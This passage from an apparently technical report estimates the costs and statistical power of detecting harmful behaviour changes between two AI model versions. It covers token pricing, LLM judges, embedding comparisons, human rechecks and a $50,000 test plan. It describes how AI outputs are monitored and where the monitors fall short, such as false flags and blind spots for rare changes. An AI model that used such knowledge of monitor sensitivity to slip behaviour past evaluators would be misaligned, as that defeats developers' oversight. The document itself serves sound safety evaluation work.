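Many public documents omit the numbers needed for such a table. Kaur reviewed nine disclosures about frontier models and found only one harm rate with both an exact number of harmful cases and an exact sample size. None of the nine reported how strongly the answers were correlated. The one exact rate comes from the model card for Claude 2, an old Anthropic model, which reports harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 prompts. The evaluators sampled five answers per prompt, but the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

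### The cost of a million answers

List prices vary widely between models, so this calculation assumes $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million tokens written, and the results scale with these prices. Each prompt has 500 tokens and each answer 1,000. The judge reads both along with 500 tokens of instructions, and writes a 100-token verdict (own calculation):

| Item | Tokens for a million answers | Cost |
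|---|---|---|
| Model reads the prompts | 0.5 billion | $1,000 |
| Model writes the answers | 1 billion | $10,000 |
| Judge reads prompts, answers and instructions | 2 billion | $4,000 |
| Judge writes the verdicts | 0.1 billion | $1,000 |

Generating and judging a million answers therefore costs $16,000. If the model also writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the cost of generation rises from $10,000 to $40,000.

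When there are more than two behaviours, judging costs more than generating the answers, because each behaviour has its own judge and each judge reads everything again. Using 20 judges costs $100,000 per million answers. One judge with a checklist of 20 behaviours would be cheaper, but Rohlfs and colleagues found that long checklists cause false flags by giving the judge more chances to misread an answer.

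At these prices, detecting the rise of 1 in 10,000 with a judge that wrongly flags 1% of answers would cost about $400,000 for both models. Having people recheck every flagged answer at $5 each would cut the total to about $9,000, assuming they make no mistakes (own calculation).

### A plan for $50,000

Suppose the developer has $50,000, ten named behaviours and a total false positive rate of 5%. One reasonable plan has four steps:

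1. Draw 200,000 recent conversations at random and have each model write one answer to each.
2. Run an open-ended test on the answers by comparing the two models' mean embeddings, with a false positive rate of 1%.
3. Run ten judges on the same answers. Repeat the verdict on every flagged answer, and send those that remain flagged to people who don't know which model wrote them. The ten counts share a false positive rate of 2%.
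4. Write 2,000 provoking prompts for each behaviour and give them to both models. One judge per behaviour is enough, and the ten comparisons share the remaining 2%.

The answers in step 1 cost $4,400, and the first ten verdicts on each answer cost $20,000 in total. If the judges wrongly flag 1% of answers, repeating the verdicts on those answers up to four times costs at most $800. If 0.1% remain flagged, close to what Rohlfs and colleagues achieved, people have to read about 4,000 answers, which costs $20,000. The provoking prompts cost about $640. This leaves about $4,000 for embeddings and for reading the answers that look most unusual.

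With 80% power, the three tests can detect these changes (own calculation, ignoring any gain from shared prompts):

| Test | Answers from each model | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended comparison of mean embeddings | 200,000 | An unnamed change in 1 of 800 answers |
| Count of each named behaviour | The same 200,000 | A new behaviour in 1 of 18,000 answers |
| Provoking prompts | 2,000 per behaviour | A rise from 5% to 8% on those prompts |

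The first row assumes that the changed answers are as distinctive as those in the earlier worked example, at distance 32 in 1,024 dimensions. If they differ only by a negation, the change must affect about 1 answer in 200 to be detected. The row also assumes that nothing else has changed. But most real updates also shift tone or length, so the developer has to read the unusual answers to learn whether any are dangerous.

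The second row assumes that the old model never shows the behaviour and that the people make no mistakes. If the old rate is already 1 in 10,000, it has to rise to about 2.6 in 10,000. The third row assumes 2,000 unrelated prompts. If they are ten variants of each of 200 ideas, with a correlation of 0.3 between variants of the same idea, the rate may have to rise to 11%.

Two checks take almost no extra effort. The developer can split the old model's answers into two random halves and run the whole procedure on them. It should report a difference no more often than the chosen false positive rate. The developer can also add some known bad answers to the judges' queue and count how many they catch.

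The best use of extra money depends on which risk worries the developer more. Spending another $20,000 only on answers would raise the sample to 1.1 million from each model and allow the open-ended test to detect changes as rare as about 1 in 1,900 answers. Doubling the judged sample would cost about $45,000 and allow the counts of named behaviours to detect changes as rare as 1 in 35,000. Counting ten more behaviours would cost about $40,000 and make each count slightly less sensitive, but it would cover changes that the open-ended test could detect only if they were at least nine times as common.
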